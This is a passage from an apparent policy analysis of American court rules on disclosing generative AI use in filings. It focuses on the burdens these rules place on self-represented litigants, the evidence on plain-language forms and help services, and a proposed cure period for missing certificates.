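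A rough calculation shows what a rule would have to achieve. It saves time overall if

f × r × C > b

where *f* is the share of filings with a fabricated citation, *r* is the share of those that the rule prevents, *C* is the number of hours each one costs other people, and *b* is the number of hours the rule adds to each filing. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 2% of 1,000 filings contain a fabrication and that each costs the opponent and the court 20 hours, or 400 hours in all. A certificate that took every filer 15 minutes would cost 250 hours, so it would have to prevent 62.5% of the fabrications to break even. A tick-box that took two minutes would cost about 33 hours and would have to prevent only about 8%. If the rule added 4.5 hours, as in the earlier invented example of a first-time filer, it would cost 4,500 hours and could not break even by preventing every fabrication.

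### Do courts with rules see fewer fabricated citations?

No published study seems to have compared courts that have disclosure rules with courts that don't. Law360 observed in 2025 that lawyers were still citing fictional cases even though dozens of federal judges had issued AI orders. That could happen whether the orders had no effect or worked well in the minority of courtrooms that had them.

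Charlotin's database alone can't show what the rules achieve, because it includes only fabrications that someone noticed. A judge who cares enough to write a disclosure order probably looks harder for fake cases, and a disclosure gives the opponent a reason to look too. A rule could therefore reduce the number of fabrications while increasing the number that are found.

A fair comparison would check the citations in a random sample of filings, whether or not anyone had complained about them. Federal districts usually assign cases to judges largely at random, and in some districts only certain judges have AI orders. Plaintiffs usually file the complaint before they know who the judge will be, so the complaints in both groups should contain fabrications at about the same rate. A difference in later filings would then suggest that the order had an effect:

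Effect = (later rate − complaint rate, with an order) − (later rate − complaint rate, without one)

If the rate fell from 3% to 2% for judges with an order and rose from 3% to 4% for the others, the effect of the orders would be a reduction of two percentage points. Researchers should also compare each judge's cases before and after the order, since judges who write orders may be stricter in other ways.

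If 2% of later filings contained a fabrication without a rule and 1% did with one, comparing only those two rates would require about 2,300 filings in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Subtracting the complaint rates would require more filings. Software could look up each citation in CourtListener, but a person would have to check the ones it couldn't find, because free databases lack some genuine cases.

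The researchers would have to report results separately for people with and without lawyers, since one group might learn something from a certificate that the other already knows. They would also have to count how many people kept filing, because a rule that scared some litigants away would reduce fabricated citations without making anyone more careful.

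## Should people without lawyers be exempt, or should courts stop asking about AI?

Since 2023, American courts have tried versions of four approaches to getting accurate filings: holding people without lawyers to stricter rules than everyone else, giving everyone the same disclosure rule, exempting some people, tools or documents, and holding every signer responsible for the citations without mentioning AI. Dropping the question about AI looks best for people without lawyers, but they still have to check their citations, and it works badly if nobody tells them that chatbots invent cases.

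### Stricter rules for people without lawyers

The clearest example is a ban that a federal court has since dropped. In April 2024 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri's *Self-Represented Litigants (SRL)* (2024), a web page of general advice, prohibited papers with any portion "drafted by any form of generative artificial intelligence". The ban applied only to people without lawyers because it appeared on a page written for them, though its wording didn't mention them. Bloomberg Law's *Missouri AI Rules Could Impede Access to Justice* (2024) counted at least 22 court rules on AI at the time and found that no other rule barred only self-represented people from drafting with AI.

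The ban on AI use by people without lawyers might have helped their opponents by leaving them fewer invented cases to look up. But courts could catch only people whose mistakes revealed that they had used AI. Anyone who obeyed the ban gave up a drafting tool that the opposing lawyer could still use. On a cautious reading, the ban also applied to a person who used a chatbot to translate her own account into English.

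The replacement notice from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri is dated September 24, 2024, according to Ropes & Gray. The court now tells both self-represented parties and attorneys that they are responsible for what they file, "including any portion generated with artificial intelligence", and cites Rule 11(b). According to Husch Blackwell's *Navigating the New Frontier*, the district requires no certificate, except that Judge Joshua Divine requires all litigants to certify, when they first appear in a case, either that generative AI will draft no part of their filings or that someone will check what it drafts.

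Lawyers also reported a ban in Texas that never existed. Brown, Walters and colleagues (2024), in *Standing Orders*, wrote that the local rules of the Eastern District of Texas prohibited generative AI for self-represented litigants. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal District Court (E.D. Tex.) Adding New Rules About AI Use*, a post on a law blog, reprints the rule, which took effect in December 2023. The rule warned that the technology may produce inaccurate content and required any litigant who "chooses to employ technology" to verify the result. It singled out people without lawyers only in its heading and official comment, and lawyers had a similar rule. A law firm can catch this kind of error by reading the rule, but a person who found only the summary in *Standing Orders* might have stopped using a chatbot for no reason.

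Since December 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas has extended its AI warning to all litigants, with or without lawyers, who must verify the whole document and not only the parts AI wrote. In *General Order Amending Local Rules* (2025), the judges explain that despite the 2023 warning they had seen "an increasing number of filings" with unverified AI output. This suggests that a warning in a local rule has little effect, although AI use was growing so fast that errors might have risen faster without it.

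One argument for treating lawyers and self-represented people differently is that only lawyers can lose a license for filing fake cases. People without lawyers also account for most of the American entries in Charlotin's database. But the same facts support explaining the risk to them more carefully, which burdens them much less than a ban.

### One rule for everyone

Judge Marcia Crone's July 2026 order in Beaumont, Texas, shows the limits of equal treatment. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas' *Disclosure and Certification Requirements for Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she recognizes that AI can help "especially for pro se litigants who often lack the resources" to pursue their cases effectively, but she requires the same certificate from everyone who drafts with AI. Filers must disclose the use and certify that they independently verified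 whatever the tool drafted and that no confidential information reached an unauthorized party.

Opposing parties gain most from a uniform rule because they get the same notice whichever side used AI. The rule doesn't single out self-represented litigants, though they still take longer than lawyers to complete the certificate.

A rule worded the same for everyone can even amount to a ban on AI for people without lawyers. *Artificial Intelligence, Local Orders, and the Courts*, by University of North Carolina law professor Shea Denning, quotes an extreme example from a Texas court. The court requires all filers, including self-represented ones, to certify that "an attorney licensed to practice law in the State of Texas" verified everything AI contributed, using traditional legal sources. A law firm can have its own lawyers do this, but a person without a lawyer would have to hire one before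 using a free chatbot for a filing.

A standing order in Colorado, apparently Judge Nina Wang's, creates a smaller version of the problem by requiring every filing to carry a certification on AI use or non-use, signed by "all individuals who contributed to the drafting". In a law firm those people are colleagues, but for a tenant they might include the neighbor who typed her answer, who may not want his name in a court file and might worry about being accused of practicing law without a license.

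### Exempting people

Some AI orders apply only to certain lawyers, so they already leave out people without lawyers. Brown and colleagues mention one by Judge Donald Molloy of Montana that covers only lawyers appearing *pro hac vice*, meaning lawyers from elsewhere whom the court has admitted for a single case. No court appears to have explicitly exempted self-represented people from a disclosure rule that otherwise covers all filers.

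Exempting people without lawyers would save them the time it takes to find the certificate, understand it and attach it. It would not protect them from penalties for fabricated citations, as Jonathan Karlen's case shows. Karlen, a business owner, represented himself in the Missouri Court of Appeals and filed a brief containing 22 fictitious cases. He apologized and said he had hired a consultant he believed was a lawyer, and hadn't known the consultant would rely on invented cases. The court acknowledged that people without lawyers face particular difficulties, but in February 2024 it dismissed his appeal and ordered him to pay $10,000 toward the other side's legal fees.

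The judges relied on ordinary rules about briefs, so an exemption from AI disclosure would have changed nothing for Karlen. A certificate might have helped him if a sentence about checking every citation had led him to ask the consultant how the cases were found. Exempting people without lawyers would therefore remove the warning from the group most likely to need it, while they could still be punished for the same errors. Their opponents would also get no notice of AI use from the filers who account for most of the recorded errors.

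### Exempting tools

Miami's state court had a more promising exemption. In the Eleventh Judicial Circuit of Florida's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Filings by Attorneys and Self-Represented Litigants* (2026), the chief judge required disclosure from anyone who used generative AI to draft content, but not from people who used it "solely for grammar, spelling, or clarity edits" and had written and verified the substance themselves. Under that rule, a man with dyslexia could have used a chatbot to correct his spelling without telling his opponent.

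Translation was not on the list. A woman who used AI to translate her account from Spanish could argue that the substance was hers, but the AI had written every English sentence, so a cautious person would have disclosed it. The same doubt applies to someone with a disability who dictates disconnected notes and has software turn them into paragraphs. A court could exempt tools that translate a filer's own account into English or put it in readable order. But translations contain errors, which is why Canada's Federal Court wants to know about them. A filer would still be responsible for the accuracy of the English, whether or not she disclosed the tool.

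The word "clarity" is hard to apply because one click can now rewrite a whole page. Miami's condition about who wrote the substance was a sensible limit, but nobody outside the filer's home could confirm she had met it.

Naming exempt products can mislead people who rely on the list. Lakewood Municipal Court's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a local rule in Ohio, bars lawyers and self-represented parties from using AI to prepare filings, but allows information from search engines "such as Westlaw, LexisNexis, or Google", which arguably permits Google's AI summaries. In October 2025 a Missouri appeals court dismissed the appeal of a self-represented man whose brief cited "AI overviews" from internet searches in place of actual cases, according to Ropes & Gray. A litigant in Lakewood could lose the same way while following the court's AI rule.

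### Exempting documents

An exemption can also depend on the kind of document. Law360's *Texas AI Disclosure Rule Applies To Briefs, Not Complaints, Judge Says* (2024) reports that a federal judge in Dallas read a disclosure rule as covering only briefs. So a self-represented man suing a credit union could not have broken the rule, even if AI had written his amended complaint. His contract claim survived the credit union's motion to dismiss.

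Treating briefs and complaints differently makes some sense, because a brief argues from legal authorities while a complaint mainly sets out what happened. Courts could exempt their own fill-in forms for the same reason, since these mostly need names, dates and facts. People answering debt suits would benefit most, because a form may be the only thing they file.

Document type is an imperfect guide to where invented cases appear, though. The AI-flagged complaints in Cohen-Sasson's study cited more law than the others, and a person can attach ten typed pages to a court form. If the aim is to stop false citations, a court can apply the duty to every citation, whatever the document type or tool.

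### Florida's rule about citations

Florida ended mandatory AI disclosure in its courts in May 2026. Several of the state's judicial circuits had adopted their own disclosure orders, and Miami's chief judge signed the latest version of hers on May 19. Nine days later, the Supreme Court of Florida amended Rule 2.515, which covers signatures on every document filed in the state's courts. In an accompanying order, Chief Justice Carlos Muñiz called the local orders "reasonable and motivated by valid concerns" but said they had created a patchwork. He barred Florida's courts from requiring disclosure or certification of AI use in any form, including through an individual judge's own procedures. Courts may still teach people about AI and warn them about sanctions.

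| | Miami's order, May 19, 2026 | Florida's rule, from June 15, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | Anyone who used generative AI to draft content | Everyone who signs a filing |
| What the filer adds | A written certificate of AI use | Nothing beyond the signature |
| What the filer vouches for | Having read and verified every citation, and the accuracy of all AI-drafted language, including facts and analysis | That the legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited" |
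| Exceptions | Grammar, spelling and clarity edits; routine legal research | None |
| Possible penalties | Striking the filing, dismissal, fines or contempt, including for failure to disclose | Reprimand, striking, dismissal, contempt, costs or fees, after notice and a chance to be heard |

Florida's approach removes the whole burden of disclosure. A filer no longer has to decide whether her translation program counts as generative AI, and her opponent doesn't learn from her signature that there may be chat records to demand. She can't be penalized for not mentioning a tool that nobody may require her to mention. She also avoids confusing instructions like those in Miami's order, which told AI users to disclose "as set forth in paragraph 8" when the certificate was in paragraph 7.

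Filers must still check their cases, with penalties as severe as dismissal. In the earlier invented example of a first-time filer, Florida's rule would save at most 4.5 of the 7.5 hours, leaving three hours of looking up cases. A defendant whose answer cites no cases has nothing to look up, so the rule adds almost no work for her.

The rule's wording creates two problems for people who cite cases. First, "accurately cited" could mean only that the name and reference are right, or also that the case supports the point, so a careful person will read each case. Second, the rule makes no allowance for honest mistakes about citations. A signer represents that there are good grounds for the document "to the best of the signer's knowledge, information, and belief", but the clause on authorities has no such qualification. Read literally, a woman who searched a free database in good faith and still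 got a case wrong has made a false representation. The judge doesn't have to penalize her and must hear her first. That is much better for her than in federal court, where Judge Berger can strike a filing without allowing a corrected one.

Opposing parties lose the advance notice that Miami's certificate gave them. The larger risk is that people new to court won't know what they have promised. In Miami, a person who used AI had to sign below a sentence about reading and verifying every citation. Under the statewide rule, anyone who signs a filing makes that promise, even if they haven't read the rule, and AI appears only in the rule's official commentary. Florida's approach will help self-represented people only if its courts use their remaining power to warn them, preferably when they file.

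The Florida Supreme Court adopted the rule before seeking comments, which it then accepted until August 11, whereas the Fifth Circuit consulted first and then dropped its proposal. Florida's rule doesn't bind federal courts, so a person in Orlando can sign a state filing without mentioning AI and may then have to copy out a certificate about it in the federal Middle District.

### New York and Illinois

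New York has a similar but weaker policy. The New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) established a policy, in effect since June, that people who submit papers "should not be required" to disclose AI use, because the duties of accuracy apply whatever tool they used. But it lets each judge adopt a rule on AI. Florida's order is much harder for an individual judge to get around because it says that courts "may not" require disclosure.

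The policy came from an advisory committee of more than 40 judges, lawyers, academics and officials. In the New York State Unified Court System's *Annual Report to the Chief Judge and Chief Administrative Judge* (2025), the committee compared bans, disclosure, special certificates and plain warnings. It also asked whether courts needed any rule, since signing a paper already certified that it contained no false factual statements. Bloomberg Law's *NY Court System Proposes Permissive AI Policy for Attorneys* (2026) reported that the committee preferred a certification "implicit in the act of signing the paper". The committee also opposed a separate rule for the state's business courts, mainly because it wanted any rule to apply everywhere.

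New York's model rule has an advantage over Florida's because it explains that AI tools can produce fictitious citations, so a self-represented person who reads it learns about the risk as well as her duty. But the rule applies to her only if her judge has adopted it.

In October 2026 the state's courts issued an AI guide for lawyers. The Professions Cloud's *New York Courts' AI Guide for Attorneys* (2026) reports that under the guide, lawyers need not disclose AI use but should verify every citation and keep a record of the checks. A Taiwanese news report, *紐約州法院祭AI指引 律師提交文件須防「幻覺」* (何, 2026), adds that the guide recommends checking everything AI produces in databases such as Westlaw and LexisNexis. That is good advice for people who subscribe to them, but a guide for self-represented people would have to explain how to do the same checks with free databases and a law library.

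The Illinois Supreme Court has taken the same side. Its policy, which Denning quotes, provides that "Disclosure of AI use should not be required in a pleading" and holds self-represented litigants, lawyers and judges accountable for their final work. Like New York's model rule, it calls for people to understand the tool they use.

### Connecticut's duty to verify

Connecticut requires AI users to verify their citations and evidence but not to disclose that they used AI. Section 4-9 of its court rules, as quoted by Law360, applies to anyone who uses generative AI "in the creation or editing of any document", and signing the document certifies compliance. Penalties can include a nonsuit, which ends a plaintiff's case, or a default judgment against a defendant. Clerks don't have to check filings for compliance.

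The rule covers editing, but it requires little of people who use AI only to improve their English. If the tool supplied no citations or evidence, they have nothing to verify. The rule is hardest on people who asked a chatbot for legal authorities and can't tell whether the answers are sound, because it puts their whole case at risk.

Connecticut's Section 4-9 still depends on where a citation came from, so when a fake case turns up in a filing, the judge has to ask whether AI produced it before deciding whether the filer broke the rule. A self-represented person may not know the answer if a relative helped her. Missouri's 16th Judicial Circuit, a state court in Kansas City, avoids that inquiry. Its order covers any document with false legal citations, "AI generated or not", and the judge begins by ordering the filer to explain why sanctions should not follow. Florida's rule also makes it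 unnecessary to ask about AI. Connecticut's Supreme Court and Appellate Court have since published their own AI rules, as Law360's *New Conn. High Court Rules Put Filers On Hook For AI Errors* reported, so a litigant who appeals has another set of rules to find.

### Asking only about evidence

The strongest case for disclosure concerns evidence, because an opponent can look up a citation but may be unable to tell that software altered a recording. The Superior Court in Cabarrus County, North Carolina, built its AI order on this difference. RAILS's *Fellowship Update* (2026), a newsletter from a Duke University program on AI in legal services, summarizes the order, which Judge Marty McGee revised in December 2025. The order requires disclosure of AI that "creates, alters, or analyzes evidence", but not of AI that helps with drafting or research, because lawyers and litigants are already responsible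 for what they file.

Denning reports that parties must generally make the disclosure 90 days before trial. McGee's reason is that discovering the problem mid-trial could "deprive litigants of a fair opportunity to be heard". Self-represented people benefit because they can draft with AI without declaring it, and because they get early warning of a doctored image that they couldn't afford to have an expert examine.

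People without lawyers can still violate McGee's order by accident. Suppose a man suing his builder uses an app to sharpen photographs of a cracked wall and asks a chatbot to transcribe the builder's voicemails. He may well have altered or analyzed evidence without thinking of it that way, and he may not start preparing until long after the 90-day deadline. The order includes a chart of common situations and comes with a short reference guide, which should help people who find them. It covers only the Superior Court, while other North Carolina courts hear custody disputes and most evictions, where people without lawyers are common.

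McGee is developing a model order that other courts could adapt. Courts that adopt the same division will need to explain to newcomers that a photograph or voicemail counts as evidence, and they might allow late disclosure when the other side has time to respond.

### What a Colorado ruling leaves open

No constitutional rule clearly stops a court from requiring disclosure. In *Hessert v. Street Dog Coalition*, a case in Colorado federal court, the plaintiff, who appears to have represented himself, objected to the standing order requiring an AI certification on every filing. He argued that the order compelled him to speak in violation of the First Amendment, violated his rights to due process and equal protection, and intruded on his work product. In April 2026 Judge Wang rejected all of these arguments in one sentence as "without merit".

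The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Constitutional Problem with Compelling AI Disclosures in Court Filings* gives the free speech reasoning that the ruling omits. Courts already compel many statements in filings, including word counts and certificates that the filer has sent the other side a copy. They also restrict what people can say at trial. Judges generally don't analyze such rules as limits on free speech, and a required statement about AI is hard to distinguish from a required word count.

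The ruling is weaker authority on equal protection. The Colorado order applied to every filing, so it didn't treat self-represented people differently on its face, and Wang didn't need to consider a rule that did. American courts usually accept a distinction between groups if it has a rational purpose, unless it is based on a trait such as race or burdens a fundamental right. A court defending a ban like Missouri's would say that lawyers, unlike self-represented people, answer to a licensing body. A challenger would reply that a ban can keep someone who can't write English from being heard at all. No published ruling appears to have tested the Missouri ban before the court withdrew it.

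*Hessert* also involved a certificate, which a person can sign and then continue with the case. An AI ban with no exception for disability aids would raise a different question in state courts, which must make reasonable modifications for disabled people under the Americans with Disabilities Act. That part of the act doesn't cover federal courts. Wang's one-sentence answer on work product concerned a statement about whether the filer used AI, so it gives little guidance on whether an opponent can then demand the filer's conversations with the AI.

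## Do plain-language forms, help and time to correct mistakes work?

A court can write any disclosure rule plainly, help people follow it and let them fix mistakes. Nobody appears to have tested these measures on an AI certificate, but researchers have tested simpler court papers and several kinds of help on people facing summonses, debt suits and divorces. Papers that ask for one simple step have done well, while help that leaves the hard part to the litigant has done much worse.

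### Redesigned court papers

The largest test involved the summonses that New York City police hand out for offenses such as disorderly conduct. The old form put the court date at the bottom, below the defendant's height, weight and hair color, and the warning that missing court would lead to an arrest warrant was only on the back. The new form moved the date and place to the top and printed the warning in bold on the front. *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court* (Fishbane, Ouss and Shah, 2020) compared the last people to get the old form from each police officer with the first to get the new one. The share who missed court was 47% with the old form and 6.2 percentage points lower with the new one, a drop of about 13%.

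In a second study, the same researchers randomly assigned 23,243 people who had given the police a cell phone number to receive texts or nothing. The texts went out seven, three and one days before the court date. Among people who got no texts, 37.9% missed court, and texts of any kind lowered that by 8 percentage points. Messages that mentioned the warrant for missing court worked better than messages that only helped people plan the trip.

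AI certificates often have the old summons's faults. Judge Moe's wording starts on the fourth page of a seven-page order, and a newcomer may never open the order. A court could print the requirement and the penalty for missing it at the top of the first paper it sends. The summons study can't show whether a bold warning would help here, because those defendants already had to appear, while a person deciding whether to sue might read the warning and give up.

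Debt suits are closer to the typical state case. In Boston, volunteer lawyers offering free help outside the courtroom outnumbered their clients three to one because so few defendants came. Greiner and Matthews (2015), in *The Problem of Default, Part I*, randomly assigned defendants to one of two mailings or to none. Both mailings roughly doubled the rate at which people took part in their cases. The Practice's *Drawn to Action* (2017) describes the contents: a friendly letter, an answer form with check boxes, envelopes already addressed to the court and the plaintiff's lawyer, a map and a sticky note for the calendar. The fuller version added a cartoon postcard and stamps on the envelopes, but did not raise participation further. The trial tested each package as a whole, so we don't know how much of the effect came from the check boxes.

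A better letter doesn't always change what people do. The Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Delinquent Debt Repayment* describes a trial in which 21,305 people who owed money to six government agencies got either the usual letter or a new one. The new letter raised the share of people who paid online from 1.49% to 2.16%, but had no effect on the overall payment rate. Clear instructions don't help people who lack the money to pay. Similarly, a clearly worded AI certificate doesn't help a signer who has no means of checking a case.

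### Why reading level is only part of the problem

About 21% of American adults had low literacy in 2019, according to Columbia News Service's *A Fair Shake* (2023), and advocates of plain language in courts usually aim for a fifth- to eighth-grade reading level. Mindlin's *A Comparative Readability Study of Plain Language Court Forms* (2012) provides some direct evidence that plain language helps. Mindlin gave questionnaires to 60 people on a jury panel and found that they understood plain-language forms markedly better than the traditional versions.

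People can understand every word on a form and still be unable to complete it. In *Court Form Accessibility*, Salyzyn, Burkell and colleagues use the concept of functional literacy, the ability to use written information to get something done. They draw on a Canadian guide that sorts the steps in a task by difficulty. Locating a fact you already know, such as your address, is easy. Flipping between a form and its instructions, comparing two pieces of information and writing your own explanation are harder.

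Shorter words would do little to make Moe's certificates easier to complete, because the certificates require most of the hard steps. Signers have to go back and forth between the certificate, the order and Rule 11. Those who used AI must explain in writing how they used it, and those who cite a case must compare what the judge decided with the point they are citing it for.

Salyzyn and colleagues studied a free online tool in Ontario that asks people questions about their family case and fills in the court form from their answers. Of 1,162 users who left the tool in the normal way, 927 finished the form, 607 of them in one sitting. These figures leave out people who closed the browser, who may have been the most frustrated. In a smaller test, 19 students filled in the form for invented families, using either the online tool or the ordinary PDF. Several PDF users ticked a claim for "costs"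 because they thought it meant moving expenses rather than the costs of the lawsuit. Users of the online tool could click on the word for a definition.

The students were fluent in English and had nothing at stake, so real litigants probably struggle more. The tool also made little difference where people had to explain something in their own words, which is a reason to leave blanks like Moe's out of a certificate.

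### Rewriting a real certificate

Word processors can estimate reading difficulty with the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, one of the measures that the North Carolina Bar Association's *Making Our Writing Easier to Read* (2025) recommends to lawyers. The result corresponds roughly to years of American schooling:

Grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

Judge Berger's certification, in the *Standing Order* (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2026), offers two options. Counted as two sentences, they contain 72 words and 132 syllables, which gives a reading grade of about 20, the level of a doctoral student. The first option is for people who used no AI in "drafting and preparation", and the second is for those who used it in "drafting", so someone who asked a chatbot for cases and then wrote every word themselves doesn't clearly fit either.

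A version with two boxes, a reason and a help number could read:

> AI tools such as ChatGPT can make up court cases. We ask about AI so that false cases do not harm you or the other side. You may use AI.
>
> Mark one box.
>
> ☐ I did not use AI to prepare or write this paper.
>
> ☐ I used AI to help prepare or write this paper. I or another person checked what AI wrote for mistakes. Every case and law in this paper is real and says what I claim it says.
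>
> If you are not sure, call the court's help line at [number].

| Text | Words | Words per sentence | Grade level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge Moe's certificate, no AI used | 253 | 36 | 18.6 |
| Judge Berger's two options | 72 | 36 | 20.1 |
| Plain version with two boxes | 96 | 11 | 3.4 |

The plain version is longer than Berger's because it includes explanations, but it keeps both of her requirements. Someone who reads at an eighth-grade level should be able to understand it easily. The exact score is less meaningful, because the Indian Health Service's *Measuring Readability* cautions that such formulas are not always accurate for forms with short sentences or phrases. The formula also rates Moe's certificate as slightly easier than Berger's, although Moe's is more than three times as long and threatens prosecution.

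Courts that want a fuller check could use RateMyPDF, a free tool from Suffolk University's law school. It also scores layout and the number of blanks, and compares a form with others nationwide. Steenhuis, Willey and Colarusso built it using about 24,000 court forms, and their paper *Beyond Readability with RateMyPDF* (2023) reports that its scores correlated with those of expert reviewers. Before adopting a form, a court should still watch a few people without lawyers fill it in.

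In Moe's case, a litigant couldn't use a plain-language version even if a help center wrote one for her. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida accepts only the exact wording there, because Moe thinks deciding whether similar wording is good enough wastes the court's time. That presumably rules out a Spanish version too.

Simpler wording also doesn't make cases easier to check. "Every case and law in this paper is real" is easy to read, but checking it could take the woman with ten citations a whole day. The plain version may even worry her more, because she now understands what she is promising. A court could add a third box for people who tried to check a case and couldn't, with a space to list it. She could then answer honestly, and the judge would know which case to look up. But some people would tick the box without trying, and the court or the other side would have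 to do the checking.

### What kind of help makes a difference?

Courts often refer people without lawyers to self-help material. The best test of that approach is *Using Random Assignment to Measure Court Accessibility for Low-Income Divorce Seekers* (Greiner, Degnan and colleagues, 2021), a study of 311 low-income people in Philadelphia who wanted a divorce. The researchers randomly offered some of them a free lawyer. According to *Trapped in Marriage* (Degnan, Ferriss and colleagues, 2018), the rest got a referral to self-help or low-cost services and an offer to answer questions by telephone. Three years later, 46% of those offered a lawyer had ended their marriages in the proper court, compared with 9% of the others.

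A phone line should work better for certificates than it did for divorces, because a certificate takes only one step and a divorce takes many. Phone help also worked better than a letter alone in the Pennsylvania food assistance experiment, where staff helped callers with the application. Both results suggest that a help line should walk callers through the form and look up their cases with them, since a line that only explains the rule may achieve little.

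Greiner, Jimenez and Lupica, in *Engaging Financially Distressed Consumers*, suggest that shame and anxiety about a debt suit are one reason people leave good material unused, because feeling threatened makes it harder to solve problems. If that is right, a notice about a missing certificate should sound calm. The plain version includes "You may use AI" partly for that reason.

Help in federal court has done less to change who wins. *Empirical Patterns of Pro Se Litigation in Federal District Courts* assessed the special services that several trial courts offered people without lawyers and found that they had not improved win rates at trial. Its author still thinks the services may give people a more thorough and dignified hearing. Help with a certificate has a smaller aim, to stop a judge from rejecting a paper before reading it, and win rates wouldn't show whether it works.

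Court navigators are trained nonlawyers who go with litigants through the courthouse, explain forms and sometimes sit beside them at hearings. Rebecca Sandefur and Thomas Clarke evaluated New York City's navigators in 2016 and found that people who had one were 56% more likely than those without help to say they were able to tell their side of the story. The city did not assign navigators at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Erwin, Fedors and Venit (2022) discussed navigators for Philadelphia's debt cases in *Enhancing Due Process in Consumer Debt Proceedings*. Nobody appears to have tested whether a navigator can help a person check an AI-written filing.

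There is even less evidence on translated materials. After the first Boston trial, Greiner's team planned a larger one in which some letters would include three languages besides English. Texas Appleseed (2024), a nonprofit, user-tested a plain-language packet for debt defendants and recommended offering it in English and Spanish. It also suggested a court pilot to measure whether the packet changes how many people respond. Translation removes an obvious obstacle, but none of this work has yet measured how much translation alone helps.

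Many people now translate court papers with AI. In the opinion article *3 Reforms To Help Pro Se Litigants Tackle Family Court Forms*, law professor Rogus (2025) argues that until courts fix their forms, chatbots can complete them and translate people's answers into English. She gives no data on how well this works, and she lists invented cases among the dangers.

Courts have begun to write guidance on AI for people without lawyers, but some of it is hard for those readers to follow. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Georgia's *Use of AI by Pro Se Litigants* reprints language from Rule 11, including "nonfrivolous argument", and tells readers that they are responsible for using AI in a way that complies with the rule. A list of three free places to look up a case would be more useful.

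No published trial seems to have given people without lawyers a free citation checker and counted their errors. A court could still check every citation in a new filing against a free database such as CourtListener, as long as it asks the filer about any citation it can't find instead of assuming the citation was invented.

### Second chances in the existing rules

Federal procedure already lets filers fix several kinds of mistake. Under Rule 11(a), a judge must strike an unsigned paper unless the filer signs it promptly after someone points out the omission. Berger's order is harsher about a missing AI certification, because she may strike the paper without allowing a corrected one.

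The Supreme Court applied the signature rule generously in *Becker v. Montgomery* (2001). Dale Becker, an Ohio prisoner without a lawyer, had typed his name on a notice of appeal instead of signing it by hand. The appeals court dismissed his appeal after the deadline for appealing had passed. The justices ruled unanimously that he could add the signature late, so the original filing still counted.

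Under Rule 11(c), which covers papers with improper content, a party who wants sanctions must send the motion to the other side and wait 21 days before filing it. If the other side withdraws or corrects the paper in that time, the party can't file the motion. The 21 days don't apply when a judge raises the issue without a motion. The judge must then describe the specific conduct and give the person a reasonable opportunity to explain it, according to an October 2025 order from the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2025). People therefore have no right to fix an invented citation if the judge finds it before the opponent complains.

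Under Rule 5(d)(4), a federal clerk can't refuse a paper solely because its form breaks a rule or local practice. The clerk has to accept it, which fixes the filing date, and leave the decision to a judge. Under Rule 83(a)(2), no one should lose a right over an accidental breach of a local rule about form. It's debatable whether an AI certificate is a matter of "form" and whether the protection covers one judge's standing order.

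Judges must also read court papers generously when the writer has no lawyer. In *Haines v. Kerner* (1972), the Supreme Court revived a prisoner's complaint because courts hold such papers to "less stringent standards than formal pleadings drafted by lawyers". This mostly helps people who have a good claim but express it badly. A person who forgets an AI disclosure certificate can't count on the same leniency, because in *McNeil v. United States* (1993) the Court declined to excuse a prisoner without a lawyer who had sued too early, and wrote that it had never suggested relaxing ordinary procedural rules for such litigants.

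Some AI orders leave less room for mistakes. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia's *Standing Order* warns lawyers and people representing themselves that making a mistake, lacking technical expertise or running short of time is typically not a good-faith excuse for breaking Rule 11 or the disclosure rule.

### Who uses a second chance?

Elections provide indirect evidence. Many American states, including Washington, let people who vote by mail correct a missing or doubtful signature after election officials contact them. Washington's state auditor found that officials rejected Black voters' ballots at four times the rate of white voters' ballots in the 2020 general election. That gap reflects both whose signatures officials questioned and who then fixed the problem, and the figure doesn't separate the two. Still, it shows that a large inequality can remain when voters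 have a right to correct mistakes.

In a close race, a campaign that wants a voter's ballot counted may call her to fix a mistake on it. Nobody has a similar interest in finding a tenant whose court filing is defective, so a court that lets tenants correct their filings has to find them itself.

### How a cure period could work

Suppose a woman answers a debt suit on day 20 of the 21 she has to respond, and forgets the AI certificate. A clerk can see that it is missing without making a legal judgment. The clerk accepts the answer, stamps it with that day's date and sends her a notice the same afternoon, without involving the judge yet. This process works only in a court where everyone must sign a certificate.

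The notice should fit on one page, with her reply deadline at the top and the consequence of not replying in bold. It should come with the blank certificate and an addressed envelope. Mail alone is risky for people who move often, so the court should also text or email her if it has her details, and do so again a few days before the deadline, as in the New York study. Only about 11% of defendants in that study gave the police a phone number, so courts should ask for one on their own forms and explain why.

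Courts could record each litigant's preferred language when a case opens and write the notice in that language, with the English beside it. If they can't afford that, they could add a line to the notice in the most common local languages, with a phone number for reaching an interpreter. Courts should accept the certificate in translation.

Three weeks is a sensible cure period, since Rule 11(c) already allows 21 days. Moe gave the parties in her case ten days to certify or withdraw old papers, and a judge in Rhode Island gave a man without a lawyer seven days to explain his citations. A week is very short for someone who gets her mail late and has to take time off work to visit a help center. Evictions and protective orders move too fast to allow even a week. In those cases the clerk could hand the person the form at the hearing.

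Once she returns the certificate, her answer should keep its original filing date, as Becker's appeal did. Otherwise, the chance to correct the mistake would not help anyone who files near a deadline, because the plaintiff could ask for a default while the certificate is in the mail. To protect the opponent, the time to respond should start again if she changes anything besides the certificate.

If she never replies, the judge could still read the answer and disregard any authority that nobody can find. Striking the answer would punish her twice if the notice went to an old address. The Tyler order of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas presumes that an uncertified paper involved no AI, so people who didn't use AI have nothing to correct and the court has no notices to send. A person who used AI and forgot the form would still need a chance to correct the mistake.

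People who repeatedly leave out the certificate should probably get a notice each time, at least until a judge has reason to think they are ignoring the rule on purpose. A missing form wastes a few minutes of a clerk's time, and a second omission may mean that the first notice was hard to understand. Fishbane and colleagues found that prosecutors, judges and other professionals were less inclined than the public to think that people miss court deliberately. Judges may also be willing to see a missing certificate as unintentional.

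### Why an invented case is harder to cure

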